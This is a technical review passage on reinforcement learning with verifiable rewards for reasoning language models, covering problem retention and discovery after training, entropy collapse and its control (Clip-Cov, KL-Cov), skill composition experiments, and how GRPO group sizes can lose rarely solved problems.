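- **Preserved:** both the base model and the trained model solve the problem at least once.
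- **Gained:** only the trained model solves it.
- **Lost:** only the base model solves it.
- **Out of reach:** neither model solves it.

The retention rate is the share of the base model's solved problems that the trained model still solves. For the second version of ProRL, it is 2,388 / (2,388 + 175), or 93.2%. The discovery rate is the share of the trained model's solved problems that the base model did not solve. For the same version, it is 48 / (2,388 + 48), or 2.0%.

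| Trained model | Preserved | Gained | Lost | Out of reach | Retention | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v1 (1.5B) | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 | 93.6% | 1.5% |
| ProRL v2 (1.5B) | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 | 93.2% | 2.0% |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 | 98.0% | 1.0% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 | 96.9% | 1.0% |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 | 99.1% | 0.3% |
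| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 | 99.1% | 0.6% |

Every model in the table lost more problems than it gained. ProRL v2, which had more training than v1, gained 12 more problems than v1 but also lost 12 more. Both versions therefore solved 2,436 problems on these tests, while their base model solved 2,563.

Nvidia reports that pass@k kept rising with more training, but its tests included Reasoning Gym puzzles. The itemized problem counts for v1 omit these puzzles, and v2 has the same total of 3,404 problems. The table therefore covers mathematics, science, programming, language and factual questions, but not the puzzles, where ProRL improved most.

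Like pass@k, these counts don't show a loss of variety on problems the model still solves, and they include lucky guesses. Guessing matters most on the AIME. On the 2024 problems, the base model solved 28 of 30 (93.3%) within 8,192 samples, and ProRL v1 solved 25 (83.3%). With that many attempts, even random guessing would almost certainly produce the right answer. The base model's answers also vary more than ProRL's, which gives it more chances to guess correctly. The Minerva results, where ProRL v1 lost 22 problems and gained none, are better evidence of a real loss because free-form answers are harder to guess.

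### What the sampling threshold means

A "lost" problem is one that the trained model now solves too rarely for the samples to show it. Wu and colleagues count a correct answer as reachable in practice only if the model gives it a probability above a threshold, ε. The number of samples determines how small ε can be. If a model fails 8,192 times in a row, its success rate is probably below about 1 in 2,700. After 2,048 failures, it is probably below about 1 in 680.

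Drawing more samples can therefore turn a lost problem into a preserved one. Suppose training cuts the chance of success per sample on a problem from 1 in 500 to 1 in 5,000. With 1,000 samples, the base model has an 86% chance of solving it at least once and the trained model has an 18% chance. With 8,192 samples, the base model is almost certain to solve it and the trained model has an 81% chance.

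Chance also moves problems between the groups. If both models solve a problem once in 8,192 attempts on average, it has a 23% chance of appearing lost and the same chance of appearing gained. These problems inflate both counts about equally, so they can't explain why ProRL v2 lost 175 and gained only 48. But for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 23 to 16 about a third of the time.

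### Why the larger models lost less

The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models probably lost less because their base models solved more problems often enough to withstand a large drop in success rate. Across five mathematics tests, the base models' average single-attempt accuracy was 55% at 1.5 billion parameters, 69% at 7 billion and 75% at 14 billion. If a base model solves a problem once in 10 attempts, training must cut its success rate more than a thousandfold before 8,192 samples will probably contain no correct answer, whereas a sixfold cut is enough for a problem it solves once in 2,000 attempts.

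OLMo-2-1B, a weaker model that Wu and colleagues tested only on mathematics, fits this explanation. It lost solutions to 104 problems and gained solutions to 83, for a retention rate of 88% and a discovery rate of 10%. A weak base model has more problems near the threshold, and training can move them across it in either direction.

However, the models come from different projects and differ in data and training methods as well as size. The 14-billion-parameter models were also not run on one of the programming tests. Some of the losses have little to do with reasoning, as 23 of the 56 problems that AceReason-Nemotron-7B lost were short factual questions.

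Answer entropy fell in all the mathematics pairs, including those that lost few problems, whether or not token entropy rose. In DAPO-32B, as in ProRL, token entropy rose (from 0.18 to 0.29) while answer entropy fell (from 1.61 to 0.61). Skywork-OR1-7B and AceReason-Nemotron-7B share a base model, but Skywork has lower token entropy and higher answer entropy. Part of the fall in answer entropy reflects better accuracy.

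### How the losses build up

Wu and colleagues also followed a shorter run step by step. They trained ProRL's base model with DAPO, an algorithm that uses decoupled clipping, and drew 256 samples for each of 675 OlympiadBench problems. After 30 steps, the model had gained 13 problems and lost 22. After 300 steps, it had gained 5 and lost 61, and pass@256 had fallen from the base model's 88.0% to 79.7%.

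A separate comparison trained the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on the same problem set, once with DAPO and once by imitation. Across six mathematics tests, with 256 samples per problem, DAPO gained 48 problems and lost 112, while imitation gained 101 and lost 50. This agrees with Yang's smaller experiment. As with distillation, though, part of imitation's advantage may come from the outside solutions rather than the training method.

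### The puzzles ProRL learned to solve

ProRL gained solutions on a few Reasoning Gym puzzles, most clearly on Dice (finding probabilities), Arc 1D (changing a row of elements), Boxnet (giving answers as structured data) and a version of graph colouring with 20 vertices. It lost solutions on others, including Leg Counting and Family Relationships, although its training had included Reasoning Gym puzzles.

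Wu and colleagues offer two explanations for the gains. On some puzzles, the base model could already do the individual steps but rarely combined them correctly, so its pass@1 was low but its pass@k rose steadily with more samples. On others, especially Dice and Boxnet, the base model had some ability but did not follow the required answer format. Wu and colleagues rewrote the prompts and accepted more answer formats to make the comparison fairer, which is one reason their puzzle results differ from Nvidia's.

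They conclude that ProRL only amplified what the base model already had. But combining known steps correctly for the first time might reasonably count as a new skill. Ordinary benchmarks can't settle this, because nobody knows exactly what a base model learned from its enormous pretraining data.

### The coverage wall

Qin, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, investigated why models learn to solve so few new problems. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters with GRPO on MATH. They drew 64 samples per problem at several temperatures and used each model's best temperature, so that a poor choice would not hide its ability. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved two new problems from a sample of its training set and none from the test set. The researchers call this limit on solving new problems the coverage wall.

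They then measured planning and execution separately. GPT-4.1-mini checked whether each attempt contained the essential steps of a reference solution and, if so, whether the tested model had carried them out correctly. Even the smallest model had a valid plan for most problems. GRPO mainly improved execution. It reduced elementary errors in arithmetic and logic but did not meaningfully reduce mistakes in high-school mathematics. However, most MATH problems have essentially one approach, so this test provides little evidence about problems where the model must choose among several.

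To study the wall directly, Qin and colleagues built an artificial task for a small model. The model had to work out a sequence of actions from an indirect description and then apply them to a starting state. Its pretraining data also contained hints that usually, but not always, pointed to the right action. GRPO at first raised pass@128 only slightly. Removing the misleading hints, reducing the number of possible actions, and quadrupling the reinforcement learning data each increased the gain. The wall therefore depends at least partly on the data, although Qin and colleagues warn that brute-force sampling succeeds more easily on such a small task than it would in real mathematics.

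### Combining known skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, invented skills so they could control what their model knew. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 functions that change strings of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. One function removes repeated adjacent letters and another reverses a string, so applying both in that order turns "tiheass" into "tiheas" and then "saehit". The model first learned each function separately by imitating correct solutions. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on problems that combined two functions, rewarding correct answers without showing how to solve the problems.

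The test problems used functions that had not appeared in the reinforcement learning stage. Accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on combinations of three functions, and from 1% to about 15% on combinations of four, though training used combinations of at most two. Reinforcement learning on single functions left accuracy near zero on these longer problems. Training the model to imitate its own correct solutions to two-function problems did little better, and accuracy on three functions never exceeded 2.6%.

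On hard problems that combined five functions, the trained model's lead grew from 4 points with one sample to about 25 points with 1,024. On one- and two-function problems, the lead shrank with more samples, as Yue and colleagues also found. Yuan and colleagues argue that new skills are hard to see on ordinary benchmarks because base models can already solve most of the problems, so there is little incentive for training to produce new skills.

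The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning on strings alone, accuracy on problems with three numbers rose from 17% to 35%. This worked only if the model had already learned the basic skills of Countdown. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown itself and found that the models could solve problems with more numbers than in training and with arrangements of operations that training had left out.

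Yuan and colleagues' starting model may exaggerate the effect. It had just been fine-tuned on single functions, and in more than half of its failures on three-function problems it ignored the combination. Reinforcement learning may partly have undone a habit from the fine-tuning. But the result depended on training with combined problems, and other experiments produced similar findings. In *OMEGA* (2025), a test built from generated mathematics problems, training on greatest common divisors and polynomial roots separately did not improve performance on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on single operations with arrays, search trees and other data structures did not reliably help with combined tasks.

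### Shortcuts that the base model was never shown

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, also controlled the pretraining. They trained a small model from scratch on an invented grammar whose rules replace short strings with single letters. If the rules include "ae" → "c" and "bc" → "a", the string "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". In pretraining, the model saw only single-rule steps like these. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for reducing a long string to a target letter.

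Each attempt could use only 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the harder problems one rule at a time. At the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts because it had learned valid shortcuts, such as going straight from "bae" to "a". These shortcuts became more common only after about 5,000 training steps, so a run of a few hundred steps would have missed them. They overtook single-rule steps at around 12,500 training steps.

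The reward did not require every step to be valid, so false shortcuts could also have spread. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain that GRPO suppressed them because it makes a step more likely if the step appears in a larger share of the successful samples than of the failed ones. Suppose 4 of 16 samples succeed, and a false shortcut appears in 1 of the 4 successes (25%) and 6 of the 12 failures (50%). GRPO then makes the shortcut less likely. Training only on successful samples would instead teach the model to imitate the successful sample that contains the shortcut.

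The shortcuts also depended on the pretraining data, emerging reliably only if it contained long chains of consecutive reductions. A model pretrained on a similar number of reductions, but with fewer in a row, developed far fewer shortcuts.

A test with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits gave similar results. It used four levels of 40 problems each, all too long to solve step by step within the token limit. The trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 problems at the four levels within 16 attempts, while its starting model rarely solved any within 1,024. The trained model also correctly used a shortcut on 7 of 9 circuits, though training had neither shown nor required it. These are new procedures by any ordinary standard. But the token limit put the problems out of reach, and with a higher limit the starting models might have solved some of them step by step.

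Reinforcement learning also needs some successes to learn from. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model trained directly with reinforcement learning on chains of four string functions stayed below 3% accuracy. A model that first learned from worked examples of combined functions began reinforcement learning at about 40% and reached about 50% with half as much training.

### Longer and larger runs in 2026

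More training steps do not by themselves show that a model has learned something new. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a run that seemed to have levelled off until another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even when answers were not marked wrong for their format. The paper also reports on 29 school word problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with its most likely answer but solved after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples, but the problems were easy, and it already solved them 23.5% of the time on a single random attempt.

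Nvidia reports in *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* that ProRL's gains diminished after thousands of steps and that the model then stagnated or got worse. Its next method, BroRL, draws more samples per problem instead of only adding steps.

*Composition-RL* (2026), the largest of the recent experiments on combining skills, used models of 4 to 30 billion parameters. It joined ordinary problems in pairs, so that the model needed the answer to one to solve the next. On chains of three problems, the 30-billion-parameter model averaged 78% accuracy after training on pairs and 58% after training on single problems. The 4-billion-parameter model improved from 40% to 69%. These figures are averages over eight attempts, so they show that the models became more reliable on chains longer than those in training, but not whether the base models could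 have solved the same chains with thousands of attempts.

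## Entropy: what its fall during training does and does not show

Nvidia designed several of ProRL's safeguards to keep token entropy from collapsing. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument for preventing this collapse: reinforcement learning gains accuracy by using up entropy, and accuracy stops rising when entropy runs out. Later experiments tested whether low entropy reliably indicates a loss of breadth, whether it causes the loss, and whether keeping entropy high prevents it.

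### A curve linking entropy to accuracy

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems. In the main runs, they used GRPO with eight samples per problem, skipped problems whose samples were all correct or all wrong, and used no KL penalty or entropy bonus.

On average across the 11 models, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. By update 800, the figures were 94% and 93%, so entropy and accuracy changed little in the last two-thirds of training.

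For each model, accuracy on the test problems followed entropy closely along a curve:

R = −a·exp(H) + b

R is accuracy, H is the average token entropy on the training problems, and a and b are constants fitted to the model and its training data. Accuracy rises as entropy falls, reaching b − a at H = 0, where exp(H) is 1. Cui and colleagues treat this value as a ceiling. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.6, for example, accuracy is 27% at an entropy of 0.5 and 38% at 0.1, and the ceiling is 40%.

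Cui and colleagues used the curve to forecast accuracy in the Qwen2.5 runs. From the first 36 steps, they predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point. Switching the algorithm for Qwen2.5-7B from GRPO to RLOO or PRIME did not change the curve, but changing the training data did.

But a good fit doesn't show that the models gained accuracy by losing entropy. Both quantities change quickly at first and then level off, so plotting one against the other would give a smooth curve even if neither affected the other. Cui and colleagues also limit their claim about the ceiling to cases where entropy runs out, and they note that entropy behaved differently in projects that used other starting models or training samples from outside the model.

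Models usually lose entropy as they gain accuracy, but they can gain accuracy without a net loss of entropy. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and switched on an entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below its starting level of about 0.37. Entropy dropped sharply, recovered, and then hovered around that level. According to the fitted curve, a model that returns to its starting entropy should also return to its starting accuracy, but accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 10% to 34%, slightly higher than without the bonus.

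### Why entropy falls

A model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. Each token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. An update changes the logits, and its effect on entropy follows in three steps:

1. If token i's logit changes by a small amount dᵢ, its probability pᵢ changes by pᵢ × (dᵢ − d̄), where d̄ is the average logit change, weighted by probability. Only tokens whose logits rise by more than the average become more likely.
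2. Entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. Small changes in the probabilities therefore change it by −Σ (change in pᵢ) × ln pᵢ. A second term cancels because the changes in probability sum to zero.
3. Substituting the first result into the second gives −Σ pᵢ × (dᵢ − d̄) × ln pᵢ. This is minus the covariance between the logit changes and the log-probabilities.

The covariance is positive when the tokens that were already likely get the larger logit increases. Cui and colleagues analyse two cases. In the simpler one, natural policy gradient, each logit changes in proportion to the token's advantage, so entropy falls if likely tokens have high advantages and rises if unlikely tokens do.

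Suppose the model must choose between three tokens, X, Y and Z, and only one leads to the right answer. To keep the numbers simple, the advantage here is the reward minus the average reward, not divided by the standard deviation.

| Token | Probability | Log-probability | Advantage if X is right | Advantage if Z is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.6 | −0.51 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Y | 0.3 | −1.20 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
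| Z | 0.1 | −2.30 | −0.6 | +0.9 |

Because the advantages average to zero, the covariance is the sum of probability × log-probability × advantage. If X is right, the sum is −0.123 + 0.217 + 0.138 = +0.232. If Z is right, it is 0.031 + 0.036 − 0.207 = −0.140. Entropy starts at 0.898. With a step size of 0.1, it falls to 0.874 if the likely token X is right and rises to 0.912 if the unlikely token Z is right.

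Entropy can also fall without any loss of breadth among correct solutions. If X and Y are both correct, each has an advantage of +0.1 and Z has an advantage of −0.9. The covariance is then +0.140, so entropy falls. The update takes probability only from Z, the wrong token, and X remains exactly twice as likely as Y.

Cui and colleagues checked the covariance result on Qwen2.5-7B, treating each whole response as a single choice. The covariance stayed positive throughout training, and entropy fell fastest when the covariance was largest. The covariance was higher on easy problems, where the model's most probable answers are usually right, and lower on hard ones. Much of the early fall in entropy therefore reflects the model becoming more confident in correct answers. The derivation is only approximate for language models because it assumes small steps and logits that can change independently,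 whereas a language model uses the same parameters in every context.

Training settings also affect how fast entropy falls. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares training on samples drawn at temperatures of 1.0 and 0.6. At 0.6, entropy either started extremely low or dropped to near zero within about 100 steps, and learning slowed and then stalled. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) examines how entropy can also drift when the program that draws the samples and the program that updates the model use different settings. In one part of its survey, 50 of 105 training reports and recipes did not disclose how training samples were drawn, which makes it hard to compare entropy curves from different projects.

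### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

A very small share of tokens has most of the effect. Cui and colleagues gave each token its own covariance score, which is high when the token is unusually likely and has an unusually high advantage, or when it is unusually unlikely and has an unusually low one. At the first step of a Qwen2.5-7B run, the average score was 0.003, but the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65. They designed two methods that restrain only such tokens:

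- **Clip-Cov** selects tokens at random from those with scores between 1 and 5, up to 0.02% of all tokens, and leaves them out of the update.
- **KL-Cov** keeps every token in the update but adds a KL penalty to those with the highest scores, the top 0.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model and the top 0.02% for the 32-billion-parameter one. The penalty discourages moving away from the model that wrote the samples, which is more recent than the original base model.

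They compared both methods with plain GRPO and with clip-higher, DAPO's form of decoupled clipping. Clip-higher raises the limit on probability increases from 20% to 28% and leaves the limit on decreases at 20%. The table gives the percent accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B after training with each method.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.8 | 16.2 | 84.2 | 45.8 |
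| GRPO with clip-higher | 35.6 | 22.3 | 77.2 | 47.2 |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 32.3 | 22.7 | 87.0 | 50.3 |
| GRPO with KL-Cov | 36.8 | 30.8 | 84.6 | 52.2 |

The averages are as published. Recomputing them from the seven separate scores changes each by less than a point and doesn't change their order. With Qwen2.5-7B, the gains over GRPO were only about two points.

Once entropy had levelled off under plain GRPO, it was more than ten times as high under KL-Cov. Clip-higher also raised entropy, but training became unstable and accuracy eventually declined. The reported scores measure accuracy rather than pass@k, so they don't show whether the models could solve more problems given many attempts.

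Older ways of controlling entropy worked less well. An ordinary entropy bonus had little effect at weights of 0.001 or less and made entropy explode at 0.01. A weight of 0.005 held entropy steady but did not beat the other settings. A KL penalty towards a fixed reference model also held entropy steady but lowered accuracy.

Cui and colleagues also report no relationship between the level at which their methods held entropy and the model's performance. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a lack of entropy is what limits accuracy, since raising entropy further should then have helped.

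Jin and colleagues repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found no clear gain in accuracy. Across five mathematics tests, plain GRPO averaged between 44.1% and 45.0%, depending on how many updates it made from each batch of samples. Clip-Cov reached 45.0%, clip-higher 44.0% and KL-Cov 43.5%.

The differences in pass@64 were larger. Plain GRPO scored 71.3% with four updates per batch and 74.4% with one, which matched KL-Cov's score. Clip-higher scored 73.8% and Clip-Cov 75.8%.

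### What low entropy predicts

Jin and colleagues report the final entropy of 19 such runs, all from the same base model. The next table shows the runs' average results by entropy level. The last column covers programming and instruction following, which the training did not include.

| Final token entropy | Runs | Mathematics, accuracy | Mathematics, pass@64 | Other tasks, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
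| Base model | – | 20.4 | 68.4 | 55.3 |
| Below 0.02 | 4 | 44.2 | 69.4 | 51.3 |
| 0.02 to 0.1 | 5 | 44.4 | 72.0 | 51.8 |
| Above 0.1 | 10 | 44.2 | 73.6 | 49.9 |

The groups had almost the same accuracy in mathematics, but the runs with almost no entropy left had a lower pass@64. Above an entropy of 0.1, more entropy did not raise pass@64. The run that ended at 0.88 scored 73.5%, and one that ended at 0.12 scored 74.4%. On the other tasks, every trained model did worse than the base model, and those with high entropy did no better than the rest. Each setting had only one run, and a single AIME problem moves the five-test average by 0.7 points, so small differences mean little.

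Entropy close to zero is therefore a reasonable warning that a model will gain less from repeated attempts on the kind of problem it trained on. High entropy is a less useful sign. Jin and colleagues found that entropy correlated closely with the diversity of responses (a rank correlation of 0.88), but they measured diversity as the share of short word sequences that did not repeat, which rewording also raises. Token entropy can rise while the final answers become less varied, as Wu and colleagues found for ProRL.

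Entropy collapse also accompanies poorer calibration, meaning that the model's confidence matches its accuracy less well. Jin and colleagues measured confidence as the average log-probability per token that a model gave its own responses. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave correct responses higher values than incorrect ones. After GRPO, values rose for both kinds of response and the gap between them narrowed. An entropy bonus reduced these changes, and a negative bonus, which pushes entropy down, made them larger.

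Because the bonus was varied deliberately, this is better evidence of a causal link than a correlation across unrelated models would be. But token entropy and confidence are almost the same measurement. Token entropy is the average of minus the log-probability over a model's own samples, so when it falls, confidence measured by average log-probability must rise. The gap between the averages for correct and incorrect responses must also shrink, because no log-probability can exceed zero. If half of the responses are correct and the overall average is −0.02, the two groups can differ by at most 0.04.

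A stricter test would measure how often a correct response still gets a higher probability than an incorrect one to the same problem. Other measures of confidence can also lead to a different conclusion. On the factual questions that Tu, Wu and colleagues used, DeepSeek-R1 was better calibrated than DeepSeek-V3.

### Raising the temperature

Yue and colleagues concluded that reduced entropy explains part of the loss of breadth but not all of it. They tested this by raising the sampling temperature, which should restore the lost breadth if low average entropy were the whole cause. They compared Qwen2.5-7B with its SimpleRL-Zoo version on AMC 2023, a set of school competition problems. At the usual temperature of 0.6, the trained model had an entropy of 0.22. At 0.9, its entropy rose to 0.47, about the same as the base model's at 0.6. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

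Temperature is an imprecise tool for this purpose. Sampling at temperature T raises every probability to the power 1/T and then rescales them to sum to 1. Suppose that at the token where two methods diverge, the base model gives the less likely method a probability of 0.3 and the trained model gives it 0.01. At a temperature of 0.6, the base model chooses that method about 20% of the time and the trained model 0.05% of the time. Raising the trained model's temperature to 0.9 increases that only to 0.6%, and also makes the wording less predictable everywhere else. With the top-p cut-off of 0.95 that Yue and colleagues normally used, the trained model would never choose the less likely method at either temperature.

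Lost entropy could therefore still cause the rest of the narrowing, if training removed it at a few decisive tokens where a higher temperature does little to restore it.

In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) matched the entropy of two trained models. Both started from Qwen3-8B and learned to operate a computer terminal by imitating recorded sessions. One learned to predict only the commands, while the other also learned to predict the terminal's output. After the same GRPO training, the second model had higher entropy and solved 27.0% of 89 test tasks within 16 attempts, compared with 23.6% for the first. Raising the first model's temperature from 0.6 to 0.64 matched their entropies, but its pass@k changed by at most 0.7 points and it solved no additional tasks.

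The adjustment was small, so a large effect was unlikely, and the original gap of 3.4 points is less than two standard errors. A related method gave the highest entropy, but a lower pass@16. The position of the entropy may explain this. Both models had similar entropy over the first few tokens of a command, and the second model's extra entropy came later, in the arguments, options and file paths. Varying these can make a failed command work.

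An experiment in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) also suggests that breadth depends on entropy at particular token positions. On 120 AIME problems, an RL-trained Qwen3-4B had a pass@256 of 58.3% at a temperature of 0.4, 61.4% at 0.6 and 59.1% at 0.8. The researchers then combined it with its base model, sampling the next token from the base model where the two models agreed and taking the trained model's most likely token where they disagreed. This raised pass@256 to 67.5%.

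The choice of temperature can also change which model appears broader. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compared Qwen3-4B, the base model, with Polaris-4B-Preview, an RL-trained version of it, on AIME 2025. With more samples at a single temperature, the base model came closer to the RL-trained model but never matched it. It did match it when its samples from temperatures between 0 and 1.4 were pooled. A comparison at one shared temperature can therefore miss problems that a model solves at another.

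### Entropy spent on wrong answers

Raising entropy may only add more kinds of mistakes. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Diversity* that an ordinary entropy bonus usually does this, because it rewards variety among right and wrong responses alike, and a problem has far more wrong ones. They took two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and trained each with and without the bonus. Across six mathematics tests, the bonus raised average accuracy by 0.3 points for both models but lowered pass@32 by 0.6 points for the smaller model and 0.3 for the larger. These differences are small, but they give no sign that the extra entropy helped the models solve more problems.

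Fu and colleagues propose measuring "effective entropy", which adds up −p ln p over correct responses only. Suppose two models each spread their probability evenly over four responses, so both have an ordinary entropy of 1.39. If all four of the first model's responses are correct but only one of the second's is, their effective entropies are 1.39 and 0.35.

Effective entropy also rises with accuracy, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge, so it does not measure breadth alone. If every response is long enough to have a log-probability of −100, effective entropy is 100 times the share of correct responses. Doubling accuracy from 30% to 60% then doubles effective entropy, even if every solution uses the same method. To check for breadth directly, Fu and colleagues compared equal numbers of correct samples. A model trained to increase effective entropy used an average of 2.68 approaches per problem,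 against 2.31 for plain GRPO.

The argument also doesn't cover problems the model has never solved, where exploration matters most. All the model's responses to such a problem are wrong, so the measured effective entropy is zero. The first success can come only from variety among these failed attempts, but this measure gives no reason to preserve that variety.

Gu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR*, changed entropy through the successes and the failures separately. Their starting point was a simple algorithm that gives every correct sample an advantage of +1 and every incorrect one −1. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen3-4B with three variants:

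- **Successes weighted as in GRPO:** A lone success among eight samples got +2.65, while failures kept their −1. Entropy stayed higher than with the simple algorithm and accuracy rose. The models also had fewer problems on which every sample failed.
- **Failures weighted as in GRPO:** A lone failure among eight got −2.65, but when seven of eight failed, each got only −0.38. Entropy was lower than with the simple algorithm, yet accuracy rose again. Failed and successful attempts often share long opening passages, so milder penalties on hard problems do less damage to the correct solutions.
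- **An ordinary entropy bonus:** Entropy rose, but accuracy improved less than in the first variant, and the share of problems with no correct sample hardly changed.

Accuracy therefore improved both when entropy went up and when it went down. Preventing near-total collapse is still sensible, because a model that writes the same response every time gives GRPO nothing to compare. Beyond that, the evidence gives no reason to aim for a particular average entropy. The better target is variety at the points where it leads to different correct solutions.

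## Rarely solved problems: why training can lose them

RLVR seems to do the most damage on problems that the base model solves only occasionally, although its objective should help with exactly these. Suppose a base model solves a problem in 1% of its samples, 0.8% with algebra and 0.2% with a diagram. Under a KL penalty of weight β, the ideal model described earlier multiplies each correct sample's probability by e^(1/β) and rescales. If A is the base model's share of correct samples, Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives the ideal model's share as

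A·e^(1/β) / (1 − A + A·e^(1/β))

When β is about 0.147, the multiplier is 891, so the combined share becomes 8.91/(0.99 + 8.91), or 90%. Algebra rises to 72% and the diagram to 18%, so algebra is still four times as likely. A smaller β brings the combined share closer to 100% without changing that ratio. Pass@k should therefore rise at every k.

In practice, training uses a few samples instead of exact averages, and it changes parameters that all problems share. The model may also be unable to represent the ideal probabilities.

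### Small groups favour common solutions

Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, analysed a simple model that chooses among several equally good options and one bad one. They proved that without a KL penalty, training with either GRPO or the simpler algorithm REINFORCE leads the model to always choose a single good option. Which one it settles on depends on chance, because an option that gains an early lead is chosen, and therefore reinforced, more often. With a KL penalty, REINFORCE keeps the good options in their original proportions, as the ideal solution does.

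*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves that the more likely a correct solution is under the base model, the more likely it is to gain probability in training. This effect comes from sampling. The paper also describes a "reinforcement bias", in which a solution's gain is proportional to its original probability. That second result assumes that training has access to every correct solution, and it only restates the ideal case, in which the ratio between correct solutions stays the same. In the example above, algebra gains 71.2 points and the diagram 17.8, so the ratio remains four to one, and only the sampling effect changes it.

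Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculated how often an update misses a rare solution. If all correct solutions together have probability μ and the rare one has probability τ, the chance that a group of N samples mixes successes and failures, and so changes the model, without containing the rare solution is

(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

For μ = 0.5 and τ = 0.05, the probability that a group changes the model but misses the rare solution is 45% with groups of 2, 66% with groups of 8 and 19% with groups of 32. Two samples often get the same reward, which leaves the model unchanged, while 32 samples usually include the rare solution. When a group misses the rare solution, the correct solutions in the group tend to gain probability and the rare one tends to lose it.

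Plyusov and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with different group sizes. The table gives average percentages over six mathematics tests.

| Samples per group | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.9 | 70.5 |
| 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 |
| 4 | 36.4 | 71.1 |
| 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 |
| 16 | 38.4 | 67.5 |
| 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 |

Groups of eight, a common choice, had the lowest pass@256. This result fits the calculation, but it comes from one set of runs on one model.

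The team also trained a model on mazes that each had only one accepted route. Pass@k still fell at large k, so competition between solutions to the same problem cannot explain all of the loss.

### When the model cannot represent the ideal

Dymetman offers an explanation that does not depend on sampling. The example is a tiny model that writes sequences of three symbols, where a sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match. The model sees only the middle symbol when it chooses the last one, so it cannot reproduce the ideal probabilities. Because there are only 27 possible sequences, Dymetman could optimize the objective using exact averages rather than sampled estimates.

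At β = 0.2, the optimized model put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one symbol. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on one of them. The ideal solution would give about 49% to the six other correct sequences.

This is a counterexample to Zhou's inference that if training loses rare solutions, small groups must be the cause. A weak KL penalty can produce the same collapse without sampling error. But a large language model sees all the preceding text, and Dymetman presents the collapse as a qualitative prediction, not a proof about such models.

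### Zhou's four classes of problem

Zhou sorts problems by how often the base model solves them. The boundary class contains problems that the base model solves in fewer than 10% of samples but has more than a 40% chance of solving within 256 attempts. The second condition requires a success rate above about 0.2% per sample.

| Class | Base model's success rate | Chance that a group of eight has no correct sample |
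|---|---|---|
| Solved easily | Above 60% | Below 0.1% |
| Reachable | 10% to 60% | 0.1% to 43% |
| Boundary | About 0.2% to 10% | 43% to 98% |
| Out of reach | Below about 0.2% | Above 98% |

At a success rate of 1%, the chance that all eight samples fail is 0.99^8, or 92.3%. GRPO's response depends on how many succeed:

- **None (92.3% of groups):** The problem contributes nothing to the update, so GRPO neither rewards the wrong answers nor protects the rare correct solution.
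- **One (7.5%):** The correct sample gets a large positive advantage and the others get small negative ones.
- **Two to seven (0.3%):** Several correct samples gain probability together, which Zhou considers safe.
- **All eight (almost never):** The problem again contributes nothing.

At a 1% success rate, a correct sample appears in about one group in 13. If the rate stayed at 1%, 20 passes through the training set would have an 80% chance of producing at least one correct sample. If updates on other problems first cut the rate to 0.1%, the chance would be 15%.

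### How other problems can erase a solution

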